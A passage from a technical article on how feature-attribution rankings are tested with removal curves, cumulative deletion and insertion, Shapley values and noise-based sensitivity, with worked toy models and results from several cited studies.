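The paper's printed formula subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the lower one. For texts of up to twelve words, they find the limits by trying every possible order of the words. Longer texts have too many orders, so they use beam search, which builds orders one word at a time. At each step, the search tries every remaining word as the next to remove and keeps only the B partial orders with the largest total drop so far. This gives the upper limit. A second search keeps the partial orders with the smallest total drop and gives the lower limit.

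This takes about B × N² model calls for a text of N words, compared with N for the ordinary AOPC. With B = 5, which was enough for most datasets, a text of 512 word fragments took about ten minutes on a data-centre GPU. The news dataset AG-News needed B = 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in that dataset have an effect only when removed together, which would make a narrow search discard the right order too early.

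They then compared the raw and normalised scores of twelve language models and eight attribution methods. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets, where 1 means normalising left the order unchanged.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
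| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising often changed the ranking of models, but it mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend it for every use except ranking methods on a single model. Some differences between models remained after normalising. On Yelp, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another with a different architecture.

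The heights of window curves also depend on the model. With windows of one feature, the correct ranking gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 for the first toy model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 for the second. Both curves fall as they should, so the trend is a fair test for each model. Comparing the heights between the two models would repeat the mistake that Edin and colleagues found in those eleven studies.

### What cumulative curves do better

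The "or" model exposes a weakness of the window test. Its first two inputs duplicate each other, as do its last two. Removing any one input changes nothing because its duplicate remains, so with one feature per window, the window curve is flat at zero. An evaluator might conclude that the model ignores all four inputs. Removing the inputs cumulatively lowers the output by a total of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 after each successive removal, which shows that the first two inputs matter together.

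Wider windows solve the problem only if the duplicates happen to share a window. The window curve is 0.7, 0.3 when x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are in the first window and x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>4</sub> are in the second, but 0, 0 when x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> are in the first. The cumulative curve is also flawed here, because the whole jump comes when the second duplicate is removed, even though the two inputs are interchangeable.

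Cumulative removal also shows how many top-ranked features must be removed to change a prediction. Hama and colleagues cite an example from Petsiuk and colleagues in which hiding about 4% of an image's pixels, in the order given by RISE, changed the classification. A window test would miss this if those pixels were spread over several windows, none of which could change the classification alone. Small windows are a particular problem for images because each may cover very little of the picture. One of Samek and colleagues' regions covers only 0.157%, so scrambling it alone may have no visible effect.

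For the "and" model, the best ranking differs between the two designs. Removing x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub> alone lowers the output by 0.7, and removing x<sub>3</sub> or x<sub>4</sub> alone lowers it by 0.3. With one feature per window, the order x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>4</sub> gives a window curve of 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, which never rises. But once x<sub>1</sub> is gone, x<sub>2</sub> no longer affects the output, so the output falls fastest if x<sub>3</sub> is removed next. The order x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>4</sub> has the highest possible AOPC, 0.925, against 0.85 for the order that passes the window test. Normalising widens the gap to 1 against 0.73. Hama and colleagues prove more generally that, when features interact, sorting them by Shapley value does not always give the best area.

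Running both designs is practical. With K windows, adding the cumulative curve to a comprehensiveness curve takes only K − 1 more model calls per sample, because both curves use the original input and the input without window 1. For 250 features in windows of five, the total rises from 51 calls to 100.

Comparing the two curves helps locate interactions. If a window's cumulative step is larger than its effect when removed alone, as with the second duplicate in the "or" model, some higher-ranked feature probably compensated for its absence when it was removed alone. If the step is smaller, the output may already have been close to its floor, as in the log-odds example, or the window may contain features that work only together with higher-ranked ones.

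## When a correct ranking must give a steady trend

A bump in a window curve points to a mistake in the ranking only if a correct ranking would have produced a steady trend. A short proof guarantees a steady trend for some models, but with others, even a correct ranking can give a curve that rises where it would be expected to fall.

Write N for the set of all features and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in S are present and replacement values stand in for the rest. The original output is then v(N), and v(∅) is the output with every feature removed. For a single input, with plain differences as the distance, the two removal curves are

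$$\text{Comp}_k = v(N) - v(N \setminus W_k), \qquad \text{Suff}_k = v(N) - v(W_k)$$

### Additive models

In an additive model, each feature i adds a fixed amount a<sub>i</sub>, which may be negative, to a constant c:

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i$$

Sort the features by signed contribution, so that a<sub>1</sub> ≥ a<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ a<sub>n</sub>, and cut the list into windows of equal size. Let A<sub>k</sub> be the total contribution of window k, and T the total for all features. Removing window k lowers the output by A<sub>k</sub>. Keeping only window k leaves an output of c + A<sub>k</sub>, which is T − A<sub>k</sub> below the original. So

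$$\text{Comp}_k = A_k, \qquad \text{Suff}_k = T - A_k$$

Every contribution in window k is at least as large as every contribution in window k + 1, and the two windows hold the same number of features, so A<sub>k</sub> ≥ A<sub>k+1</sub>. Therefore, the comprehensiveness curve cannot rise and the sufficiency curve cannot fall.

The two heights add up to T at every window, so the curves are mirror images and the second curve adds no information, as in the six-feature example. With plain differences, this is true even when some contributions are negative.

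The proof assumes that every window contains the same number of features. For example, contributions of 3, 1, −2, −2 and −2 are in the right order, but windows of two give a comprehensiveness curve of 4, −4, −2. The curve rises at the end because the last window contains one negative contribution instead of two. The proof also assumes that the attribution method and the test use the same replacement values, because a feature's contribution can depend on the replacement value.

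If each input has its own ranking, every input's curve falls, and so does the average curve. If the whole dataset shares one ranking, the average curve's height at a window is the sum of the average contributions of the features in that window. The average curve is then guaranteed to fall only if the features are sorted by average signed contribution, not by average absolute contribution.

### Increasing functions of an additive score

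Logistic regression is additive in its log-odds but not in its probabilities. The order result survives all the same. If h is any increasing function and the model's output is h applied to an additive score, then

$$\text{Comp}_k = h(c + T) - h(c + T - A_k), \qquad \text{Suff}_k = h(c + T) - h(c + A_k)$$

The first expression increases with A<sub>k</sub>, and the second decreases. Since A<sub>k</sub> decreases from the top of a correct ranking to the bottom, comprehensiveness falls and sufficiency rises, as before.

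The curves are no longer mirror images, though. In the earlier log-odds example, the comprehensiveness curve was 0.863, 0.612, 0.150. The sufficiency curve is 0.762, 0.874, 0.880, so the heights add up to 1.625, 1.486 and 1.030 rather than to a constant. The sufficiency curve barely separates the last two windows because neither window alone can raise the probability far above zero.

Even so, both curves depend on the window only through A<sub>k</sub>. If h is strictly increasing, comprehensiveness therefore rises at exactly the steps where sufficiency falls, so the two curves give the windows the same order. If one curve passes and the other fails on a single input, an evaluator can conclude that the model is not an increasing function of an additive score, whether or not the ranking is right.

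For models of this kind, good attribution methods also produce the right order. Hama and colleagues show that the Shapley values come out in the same order as the contributions to the score, because adding the feature with the larger contribution to any set of other features raises the output at least as much. Integrated gradients gives the same order when the score is linear. Its value for feature i is

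$$\text{IG}_i = a_i \int_0^1 h'(c + \alpha T)\, d\alpha$$

and the integral is the same for every feature.

A shared ranking can still fail to give a steady trend, even for logistic regression. Suppose one note has log-odds of 10 and another has log-odds of 1. "Sepsis" contributes 6 in the first note and is absent from the second, while "antibiotics" contributes 2 in each. "Sepsis" contributes more on average, 3 against 2, but removing it lowers the first note's probability by only 0.018, because the model was almost certain. The average drop is 0.009. Removing "antibiotics" lowers the second note's probability from 0.731 to 0.269, for an average drop of 0.231. With "sepsis" ranked first and windows of one word, the comprehensiveness curve goes up.

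The result also does not extend to a model that uses the softmax function to divide probability among ten diagnoses. Each diagnosis's probability then depends on all ten scores, so removing a word can lower that probability by raising the score of another diagnosis.

### A condition that covers both cases

The comparison that Hama and colleagues make between two features leads to a more general guarantee. Say that feature i *dominates* feature j if, for every set S of other features,

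$$v(S \cup \{i\}) \ge v(S \cup \{j\})$$

In other words, i is at least as useful as j whatever other features are present. If every feature dominates all those ranked below it, windows of equal size must give the expected trends.

An input that lacks window k still contains window k + 1. If we replace the features of window k + 1, one at a time, with those of window k, the output never falls, because each new feature dominates the one it replaces. The input then lacks window k + 1 instead, so removing window k lowers the output at least as much as removing window k + 1. Making the same replacements in an input that contains only window k + 1 shows that the sufficiency curve can't fall.

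Additive models meet this condition when their features are sorted by signed contribution, and so do increasing functions of such models. Most other models probably don't, because the inequality has to hold for every set S. In each of the next three examples, a feature fails to dominate one ranked below it.

### Redundant features

Consider a model with three inputs, all equal to 1, and a replacement value of 0:

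$$f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

Its output is 1.3. The first two inputs are interchangeable, and either one is enough to produce the whole of the first term, so they split the credit for it and have Shapley values of 0.5 each. The third feature's is 0.3. Ranking x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> is correct by the Shapley standard, but whether it passes the window test depends on the curve and the window size:

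| Window size | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0, 0, 0.3 (fails) | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 (passes) |
| Two features | 1.0, 0.3 (passes) | 0.3, 1.0 (passes) |

Removing x<sub>1</sub> alone changes nothing because x<sub>2</sub> is still there. Removing x<sub>3</sub> costs 0.3, so the least important feature seems to be the most important one. The sufficiency curve doesn't have this problem, because an input that contains only x<sub>1</sub> has no duplicate to compensate for anything. (The second window of two holds only x<sub>3</sub>. A fourth input that the model ignores would fill it without changing any number in the table.)

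In terms of dominance, x<sub>1</sub> is worth more than x<sub>3</sub> when x<sub>2</sub> is absent and less when x<sub>2</sub> is present.

Medical text is quite redundant. *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal* describes a test that used SHAP and LIME to find which words a classifier needed. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs for similar inputs. With only the five most important words according to either method, the classifier was about as accurate as with the whole report. It was also about as accurate when the researchers removed those five words and kept the rest.

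Those five words are the first window in a test with windows of five. Measured by accuracy, the comprehensiveness curve would start near zero, and a later window could easily score higher. The probabilities may have changed more, since accuracy changes only when the predicted class does. Keeping only the top words was more informative. When only the five words that integrated gradients ranked highest were kept, accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.70, and the researchers concluded that the method had missed words the classifier relied on.

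### Features that matter only together

The earlier classifier that uses "clostridium" and "difficile" only as a pair, and "diarrhea" on its own, can be written as

$$f = 0.6\,x_1 x_2 + 0.2\,x_3$$

The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so the two halves of the bacterium's name rank above the symptom. With windows of one word, the comprehensiveness curve is 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and passes. The sufficiency curve is 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and fails, because "clostridium" alone adds nothing to the output while "diarrhea" alone adds 0.2. Redundant features gave the reverse result. As before, both curves pass with windows of two words, because the two halves of the name then share a window.

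Words that the model uses in combination are more likely to stay together in windows of five, but in a list of 250 features we can't expect every important combination to do so. This especially affects the sufficiency curve, because keeping only one window removes every feature outside it. A feature that the model uses only in combination with features outside its window will look worthless.

### Contributions that cancel

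Interactions aren't needed for a failure. This model is additive:

$$f = 3x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 + x_4$$

With all inputs equal to 1, the output is 2. An analyst looking for features with large effects in either direction will rank by absolute size, which puts x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> first. With windows of two features, removing the top window leaves the output unchanged because the contributions of x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> cancel, while removing the bottom window changes it by 2. Sufficiency also fails, falling from 2 to 0.

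The results for comprehensiveness depend on how the analyst ranks the features and how the evaluator measures distance:

| Ranking | Distance | Windows of one | Windows of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed contribution | Plain difference | 3, 1, 1, −3 (passes) | 4, −2 (passes) |
| By signed contribution | Absolute difference | 3, 1, 1, 3 (fails) | 4, 2 (passes) |
| By absolute size | Plain difference | 3, −3, 1, 1 (fails) | 0, 2 (fails) |
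| By absolute size | Absolute difference | 3, 3, 1, 1 (passes) | 0, 2 (fails) |

Only the combination in the first row passes at both window sizes, and it is the one the proof for additive models covers. Ranking by absolute size and measuring absolute differences passes only when each window holds a single feature.

In the clinical test, Zhou and colleagues plot their Gradient SHAP scores as average effects on the magnitude of the output, which suggests they ranked features by absolute size. If so, a window of five features can include both words that raise the probability of a diagnosis and words that lower it, and their effects can cancel.

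Opposing contributions probably occur in real clinical models. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) reports a test of models that predict whether a patient's cancer will spread. The researchers masked features from most to least important, from least to most important and in random order. Masking the less informative features could briefly push the output further towards the positive class. We would expect this if some low-ranked features counted against metastasis, although interactions between features could have the same effect.

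*CID* attributes irregular changes in a cumulative curve to interactions, correlated features or non-linearity in the model. Negative contributions can also cause them, since removing one raises the output even in an additive model. Non-linearity alone doesn't always disrupt a trend. For example, a non-linear logistic function applied to an additive score can't make either window curve change direction on a single input.

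### Three meanings of "contribution"

The failures with redundant features and with features that matter only together have the same cause. The Shapley value and the two window curves measure different things, and they agree only when features don't interact. For a single feature i, the three quantities are

$$\text{removal from the full input:}\quad v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

$$\text{addition to an empty input:}\quad v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

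$$\text{Shapley value:}\quad \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\big]$$

The comprehensiveness curve shows the effect of removing features from the full input, while the sufficiency curve, turned upside down, shows the effect of adding them to an empty input. In the last formula, the sum runs over every set S that contains feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

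| Model | Feature | Removal from full | Addition to empty | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) + 0.3x<sub>3</sub> | x<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| | x<sub>3</sub> | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + 0.2x<sub>3</sub> | x<sub>1</sub> | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| | x<sub>3</sub> | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the Shapley formula for n features, the sets of each size that contain feature i have a total weight of 1/n. The only such set of size n is the full input, and the only one of size 1 is feature i alone. With 250 features and windows of one feature, the two curves measure terms that make up 2/250, or 0.8%, of the weight in a Shapley value. The other 99.2% is on sets of 2 to 249 features, which neither curve measures.

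*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that the Shapley values are the only scores with four properties, including that they account exactly for the model's output. This is a strong argument for using them, but the example with the maximum shows that scores with all four properties can still rank features differently from their effects on the full input.

An evaluator who sees a Shapley ranking fail may have found only that the two definitions of importance differ. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The practical remedy is to decide first what importance should mean. If a hospital wants to know how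 a prediction would change if a word were missing from an otherwise complete note, removal from the full input is the right standard, and a redundant word should score 0.

### Combining the two curves

When interactions involve at most two features, the Shapley value is exactly halfway between the other two quantities, as in all four rows of the table. The effect of removing a feature from the full input includes all of each interaction involving that feature, the effect of adding it to an empty input includes none, and the Shapley value includes half.

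The same is true of whole windows. An interaction between two features in the same window counts in full under all three definitions, and one between features in different windows counts as a whole, nothing or a half. The Shapley values in window k therefore add up to

$$\sum_{i \in W_k} \phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Comp}_k - \text{Suff}_k + v(N) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

where φ<sub>i</sub> is the Shapley value of feature i. The last two terms are the same for every window. If the features are in Shapley order and the windows are equal, the *difference* Comp<sub>k</sub> − Suff<sub>k</sub> must fall, even when one of the curves goes the wrong way. For the redundant features it is −0.3, −0.3, −0.7, and for the bacterium example −0.2, −0.2, −0.4. An evaluator can compute it from the two existing curves without running the model again.

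Interactions among three features break the rule. In the model x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> + 0.4x<sub>4</sub>, the first three features have Shapley values of one third each and x<sub>4</sub> has 0.4, so x<sub>4</sub> ranks first. The difference is −0.6 for x<sub>4</sub> and −0.4 for each of the others, so the difference rises after the first-ranked feature.

### Shapley order in cumulative tests

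Interactions also affect cumulative tests, and Hama and colleagues work out how. They write Δ<sub>u</sub> for the interaction of a set of features u, meaning the part of the output that appears only once every feature in u has been added. If u contains a single feature, Δ<sub>u</sub> is that feature's effect on its own. For an insertion test that adds n features in a given order, they prove that the area under the curve, which they compute by summing the outputs at all the steps, is

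$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{u} (n - \lceil u \rceil + 1)\,\Delta_u$$

Here ⌈u⌉ is the position of the last member of u in the order. An interaction contributes nothing to the curve until its last member is added, and then it contributes at every remaining step. A good order therefore completes positive interactions early and leaves at least one member of each negative interaction until late.

They use this formula to give an example where the Shapley order is not the best. Three features have separate effects of 3, 2 and 1, and the first two have an interaction of A, which lies between −2 and −1. If A is −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Adding the features in that order gives outputs of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to 11. Adding the third feature before the second gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5. No such example exists with only two features.

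The window test has a problem at the same point. In Shapley order, the comprehensiveness curve for these three features is 1.5, 0.5, 1.0, which rises at the end. In the order with the larger area, it is 1.5, 1.0, 0.5. Both tests reduce to comparing the output when features 1 and 2 are present with the output when features 1 and 3 are present. The Shapley order does better on the sufficiency curve, where its values are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5.

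In practice, Shapley rankings do well on cumulative tests. Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods on two networks, one that predicts house prices in Bangalore and one that predicts the invariant mass from electron collisions recorded at CERN. The collision data have 16 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values with 65,536 model evaluations per explanation. When they compared each collision with a similar one that had a very different prediction, the Shapley order had the highest average insertion area, 18.54, measured above a straight line between the curve's endpoints. Integrated gradients came second with 18.29. For house prices, an approximation to the Shapley values scored best on insertion and nearly tied with two other methods on deletion. The study tested only five alternatives to the Shapley order, so a better order may exist.

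*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) compares the Shapley value with the nucleolus, another rule from game theory, which divides a joint payoff so that the most dissatisfied group's shortfall is as small as possible. For a model that forecasts retail orders, the nucleolus gave the better ranking on a cumulative deletion test, scoring 0.412 against 0.380 for the Shapley order (higher is better). For a second model, which predicts mobile phone prices, all the attribution methods ranked the features identically and scored 0.980.

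Hama and colleagues also show that random orders can reveal interactions. For an additive model, the area between the insertion curve and the straight line averages zero over all orders. In general, the average is

$$\frac{n+1}{2} \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \frac{1 - |u|}{1 + |u|}\,\Delta_u$$

so each interaction shifts it in the opposite direction to its own sign. When they paired collisions completely at random, random orders had an average area of 3.80 for insertion and −3.80 for deletion, clear evidence of interactions. The two figures should cancel, since their sum averages zero for any model. An average near zero is weaker evidence of additivity, because positive and negative interactions can offset each other.

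### Nested subsets

Another condition for a well-defined order comes from *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. Let T<sub>m</sub>* be the set of m features that best preserves the model's output. The condition is that each best set contains the one before it:

$$T_m^* \subset T_{m+1}^* \quad \text{for every } m$$

If this condition holds, the top k features in the ranking with the largest insertion area are the best set of k features, for every k. Additive models satisfy the condition. The bacterium example violates it, because the best pair of words leaves out the best single word.

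The condition does not guarantee steady window curves. In the model max(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) + 0.3x<sub>3</sub>, one best set of each size is {x<sub>1</sub>}, then {x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>}, then all three. These sets are nested, so the best order is x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>. With windows of one, that order gives a comprehensiveness curve of 0, 0.3, 0 and a sufficiency curve of 0.3, 1.0, 0.3, neither of which is steady. A redundant feature such as x<sub>2</sub> belongs at the end of a list read from the top down, but a window of one tests it alone, where it is as good as the feature it duplicates.

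### Interactions in a production model

Pinterest has measured how far real models depart from additivity. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding features that the company's recommendation models can do without. One experiment used 1.5 million examples and a model that ranks images for users, with its weights held fixed. It measured accuracy by how reliably the model scored positive examples above negative ones.

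The experiment started with 189 groups of features that had each passed an individual test, in which shuffling only that group's values did not reduce the model's accuracy. Often accuracy improved slightly. If these effects were additive, shuffling all the groups together would have improved accuracy by 6.554%, but the measured improvement was 3.084%.

They also shuffled the groups cumulatively, starting with those that had seemed least important. The improvement peaked at 3.899% after 64 groups and then shrank. Of the 176 steps with a non-zero effect, 68 made the model less accurate, although none of the groups added at those steps had done so when shuffled alone. When the model predicted whether a user would click through, the effects of shuffling each group alone added up to −10.698%, but the effect of shuffling the groups together was +1.996%.

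Arun and colleagues then averaged each group's effect over 20 random orders, a standard way to estimate Shapley values. The estimate of the total was precise, at 3.079% with a standard error of 0.008%, but the division among the groups was not. Only 53 of 176 groups had a positive effect in all 20 orders. Some features enter the model in two places, and the estimates could give the two copies opposite signs, such as +0.080% and −0.050% for one group. Since the experiment shuffles both copies, only their joint effect is well defined.

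The size of an effect also depended on when it was measured. Groups that were among the first 38 to be shuffled improved accuracy by an average of 0.0327%, and those among the last 38 by 0.0030%. Arun and colleagues ran every order both forwards and backwards, so the groups in the two positions were equally strong on average.

These figures come from shuffling values across a dataset, not from removing features from single inputs. All 189 groups were also weak to begin with, so the figures don't show that strong features interact as much. Averaging over orders mostly preserved the top of the individual ranking, and most disagreements were in the tail. If the same holds for other models, a bump near the top of a comprehensiveness curve is better evidence of a misplaced feature than one near the bottom, where a small interaction can easily outweigh the difference between two windows.

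## The noise version and what it measures

The guarantees for additive models apply only to the two removal curves. The sensitivity curve can rise under a correct ranking even when the model just adds up its weighted inputs, because noise measures how strongly the output responds to a change in a feature. That response can be strong even if the feature contributed little to the prediction.

### The smallest change that flips a prediction

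The sensitivity criterion began as a search for the most damaging change, with no random noise involved. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, wanted a test that needed no replacement values. They assumed that even small changes to the important features could flip a prediction, while changes to the other features would have less influence. For an input x with predicted class y and a set of features S, they define

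$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y \;\text{ and }\; \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

This measure is the size of the smallest change to the features in S that flips the prediction. The experiments use p = 2, which makes the size an ordinary straight-line distance. When S holds the top-ranked features, a low value is good. The experiments also include the opposite test, in which only the features outside the top set may change and a high value is good.

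Yin and colleagues brought the criterion to text by changing the words' numerical representations, called embeddings:

$$\epsilon_{r_k} = \min \|\delta_{r_k}\|_F \quad \text{such that} \quad f(e(x) + \delta_{r_k}) \neq y$$

Here e(x) holds the embeddings of the whole text, r<sub>k</sub> is the set of top-ranked words, and δ is zero for every word outside r<sub>k</sub>. The Frobenius norm, marked F, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

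Finding the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks, so both groups approximate it with projected gradient descent, a standard method of attacking a network:

1. Pick a maximum size for the change.
2. Move the top-ranked embeddings one step in the direction that most reduces the model's confidence in its original prediction.
3. If the total change is now too large, scale it back to the maximum.
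4. Take up to 100 such steps.
5. If the prediction flips, try a smaller maximum, and otherwise a larger one, until the two close in on a value.

The result is an upper bound, because the attack may miss a smaller change that would also have worked. A weak attack can therefore make a good ranking look bad.

Both groups repeat the search for larger and larger top sets (from 10% to 50% of the words for Yin and colleagues) and report the area under the curve, so their tests are cumulative. According to *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022), the curve reaches its minimum as soon as the top set contains every feature that the smallest successful attack on the whole input would alter. The order of the features ranked below that point doesn't affect the score. An evaluator could instead run the search on one window at a time and expect the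 curve to rise, since less important windows should need larger changes.

### Fixed noise instead of a search

Zhou and colleagues measure the change in output instead of the noise needed to flip the prediction, so a high score is good in their Gaussian version and bad in the adversarial one.

The Gaussian version has a closer relative in the prediction gap on important features, or PGI. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for attribution methods, compute it by adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to the top k features and holding the rest constant:

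$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x + \varepsilon_{S_k})\big|$$

S<sub>k</sub> is the set of top k features, and the score is the area under this quantity over all values of k. Shanklin and colleagues group PGI with comprehensiveness and the AOPC because all three score a ranking higher if disturbing its top features changes the output. Only PGI discards the sign of the change. For text, *In-Context Explainers* (2023) keeps the name PGI but removes words instead of adding noise, which makes the score an unsigned form of comprehensiveness.

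Adding Gaussian noise takes much less compute than an attack because each draw needs only one model call. The attack needs a gradient at every step, and it could take 1,000 steps for each window of each text if the binary search tried ten sizes.

Random noise also moves the output much less than an adversarial change of the same length, because most of the noise points in directions that hardly affect the output. In a linear model with 100 perturbed numbers, an adversarial change moves the output about 12.5 times as far as typical random noise of the same length.

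### What the noise measures in a linear model

Take a linear model with weights w<sub>i</sub>, and add independent Gaussian noise ε<sub>i</sub> with standard deviation σ to the features in window W<sub>k</sub>. The output changes by

$$f(x + \varepsilon_{W_k}) - f(x) = \sum_{i \in W_k} w_i \varepsilon_i$$

The feature values have cancelled out. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, here with mean zero and variance σ²Σw<sub>i</sub>². The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so

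$$\text{Sens}_k = \sigma \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\, \sqrt{\sum_{i \in W_k} w_i^2}$$

The height of the curve depends on the weights alone. A feature's contribution depends on its weight *and* its value. With zero as the baseline, two features might look like this:

| Feature | Weight | Value | Contribution | Noise effect, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.19 |

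Feature A contributed more, so a correct ranking by contribution puts it first. With windows of one feature, the comprehensiveness curve falls from 5 to 2, but the sensitivity curve rises from 0.80 to 3.19. A spike can therefore appear even when features are correctly ranked by contribution. The spikes that Zhou and colleagues found in clinical data don't by themselves show that features were out of order.

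In the six-feature example, the sensitivity curve fell only because every feature had the value 1, which made the weights equal to the contributions.

The adversarial version has the same property. If a linear classifier's output is m above the threshold for its predicted class, the smallest change to window k that flips the prediction has size

$$\epsilon^*_{W_k} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in W_k} w_i^2}}$$

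If the output is 7 and the threshold is 0, flipping the prediction requires changing feature A by 7 but feature B by only 1.75. For a single input, both versions order the windows by their weights.

### Two kinds of importance

Several papers separate these two kinds of importance. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that a contribution is in units of output, while a sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) states that the two converge only when the model is linear. Even then they need a conversion. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) explains that a sensitivity has to be multiplied by the input to estimate the change in output.

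The plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, so for a linear model it returns the weights. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tested it on a regression problem and found that it gave three features with linear effects a score close to one, whatever their values. The paper concludes that the gradient is unsuitable for explaining a feature's effect on an individual prediction. However, ranking features by gradient is exactly what scores well in a noise test.

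Agarwal and colleagues' results for logistic regression fit this account. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, ranking by gradient gave a PGI of 0.076, while ranking by SHAP gave 0.045, barely better than the 0.039 of a random ranking. On an income dataset, the scores were 0.124 for the gradient, 0.062 for SHAP and 0.043 for a random ranking. SHAP values for a model of this kind depend on how far each feature is from its average, so a low score here need not mean that the SHAP values are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless treat the model's coefficients as the ground truth, and by that standard the gradient ranking is correct. Integrated gradients also matched the coefficients perfectly in their test. That would be very unlikely if the scores had been multiplied by the distance from the baseline, as is usual, so the benchmark probably left that step out.

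Something similar happened in Hsieh and colleagues' adversarial test on photographs, where lower scores are better. The plain gradient scored 45.53, a random ranking 56.11 and SHAP 60.02. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient did well because it uses no reference value. Another possible explanation, based on the linear case, is that the gradient measures almost the same thing as the test.

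Among the three methods in the clinical comparison, the noise test should favour feature permutation. Shuffling a feature in a linear model changes the output by the feature's weight times the difference between its original and shuffled values. If the features vary by similar amounts, feature permutation ranks them by weight, as the noise does. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply the weight by the feature's distance from a baseline, which can change the order.

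*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) goes further and argues that metrics like PGI encode a particular choice of sensitivity analysis without meaningfully evaluating an explanation. That seems too strong. If an analyst wants to know where small measurement errors would change the prediction, sensitivity is the right kind of importance, and adding noise is a reasonable way to test it.

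### Where noise does better than removal

Noise effects don't cancel, because the formula squares the weights. For the earlier model 3x<sub>1</sub> − 3x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>4</sub>, the ranking by absolute size failed the comprehensiveness test with windows of two because the first two contributions cancel. With σ = 1, the noise effects of the same two windows are 3.39 and 1.13, so the sensitivity curve falls as it should.

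However, noise can't test a signed ranking. A signed ranking puts x<sub>2</sub> last, but with windows of one feature the noise effects are 2.39, 0.80, 0.80 and 2.39, so x<sub>2</sub> has as large an effect as the feature ranked first. An evaluator who runs all three curves on one ranking should expect this conflict whenever some features count strongly against the prediction.

Noise can also reveal a redundant feature that removal misses. In the model max(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) + 0.3x<sub>3</sub>, where x<sub>2</sub> duplicates x<sub>1</sub>, removing x<sub>1</sub> alone has no effect, but noise sometimes pushes x<sub>1</sub> above x<sub>2</sub>. With noise, the sensitivity curve is 0.40, 0.40, 0.24, which is in the expected direction.

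### How much noise to add

In a linear model, doubling σ doubles every point on the curve and leaves the order of the windows alone. In other models the order can depend on σ. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output if x<sub>1</sub> is above zero and also adds 0.05x<sub>2</sub>, and that both features have the value 2. Their contributions are 1 and 0.1. The average effects of noise on each feature are:

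| σ | Noise on x<sub>1</sub> | Noise on x<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.460 | 0.798 |

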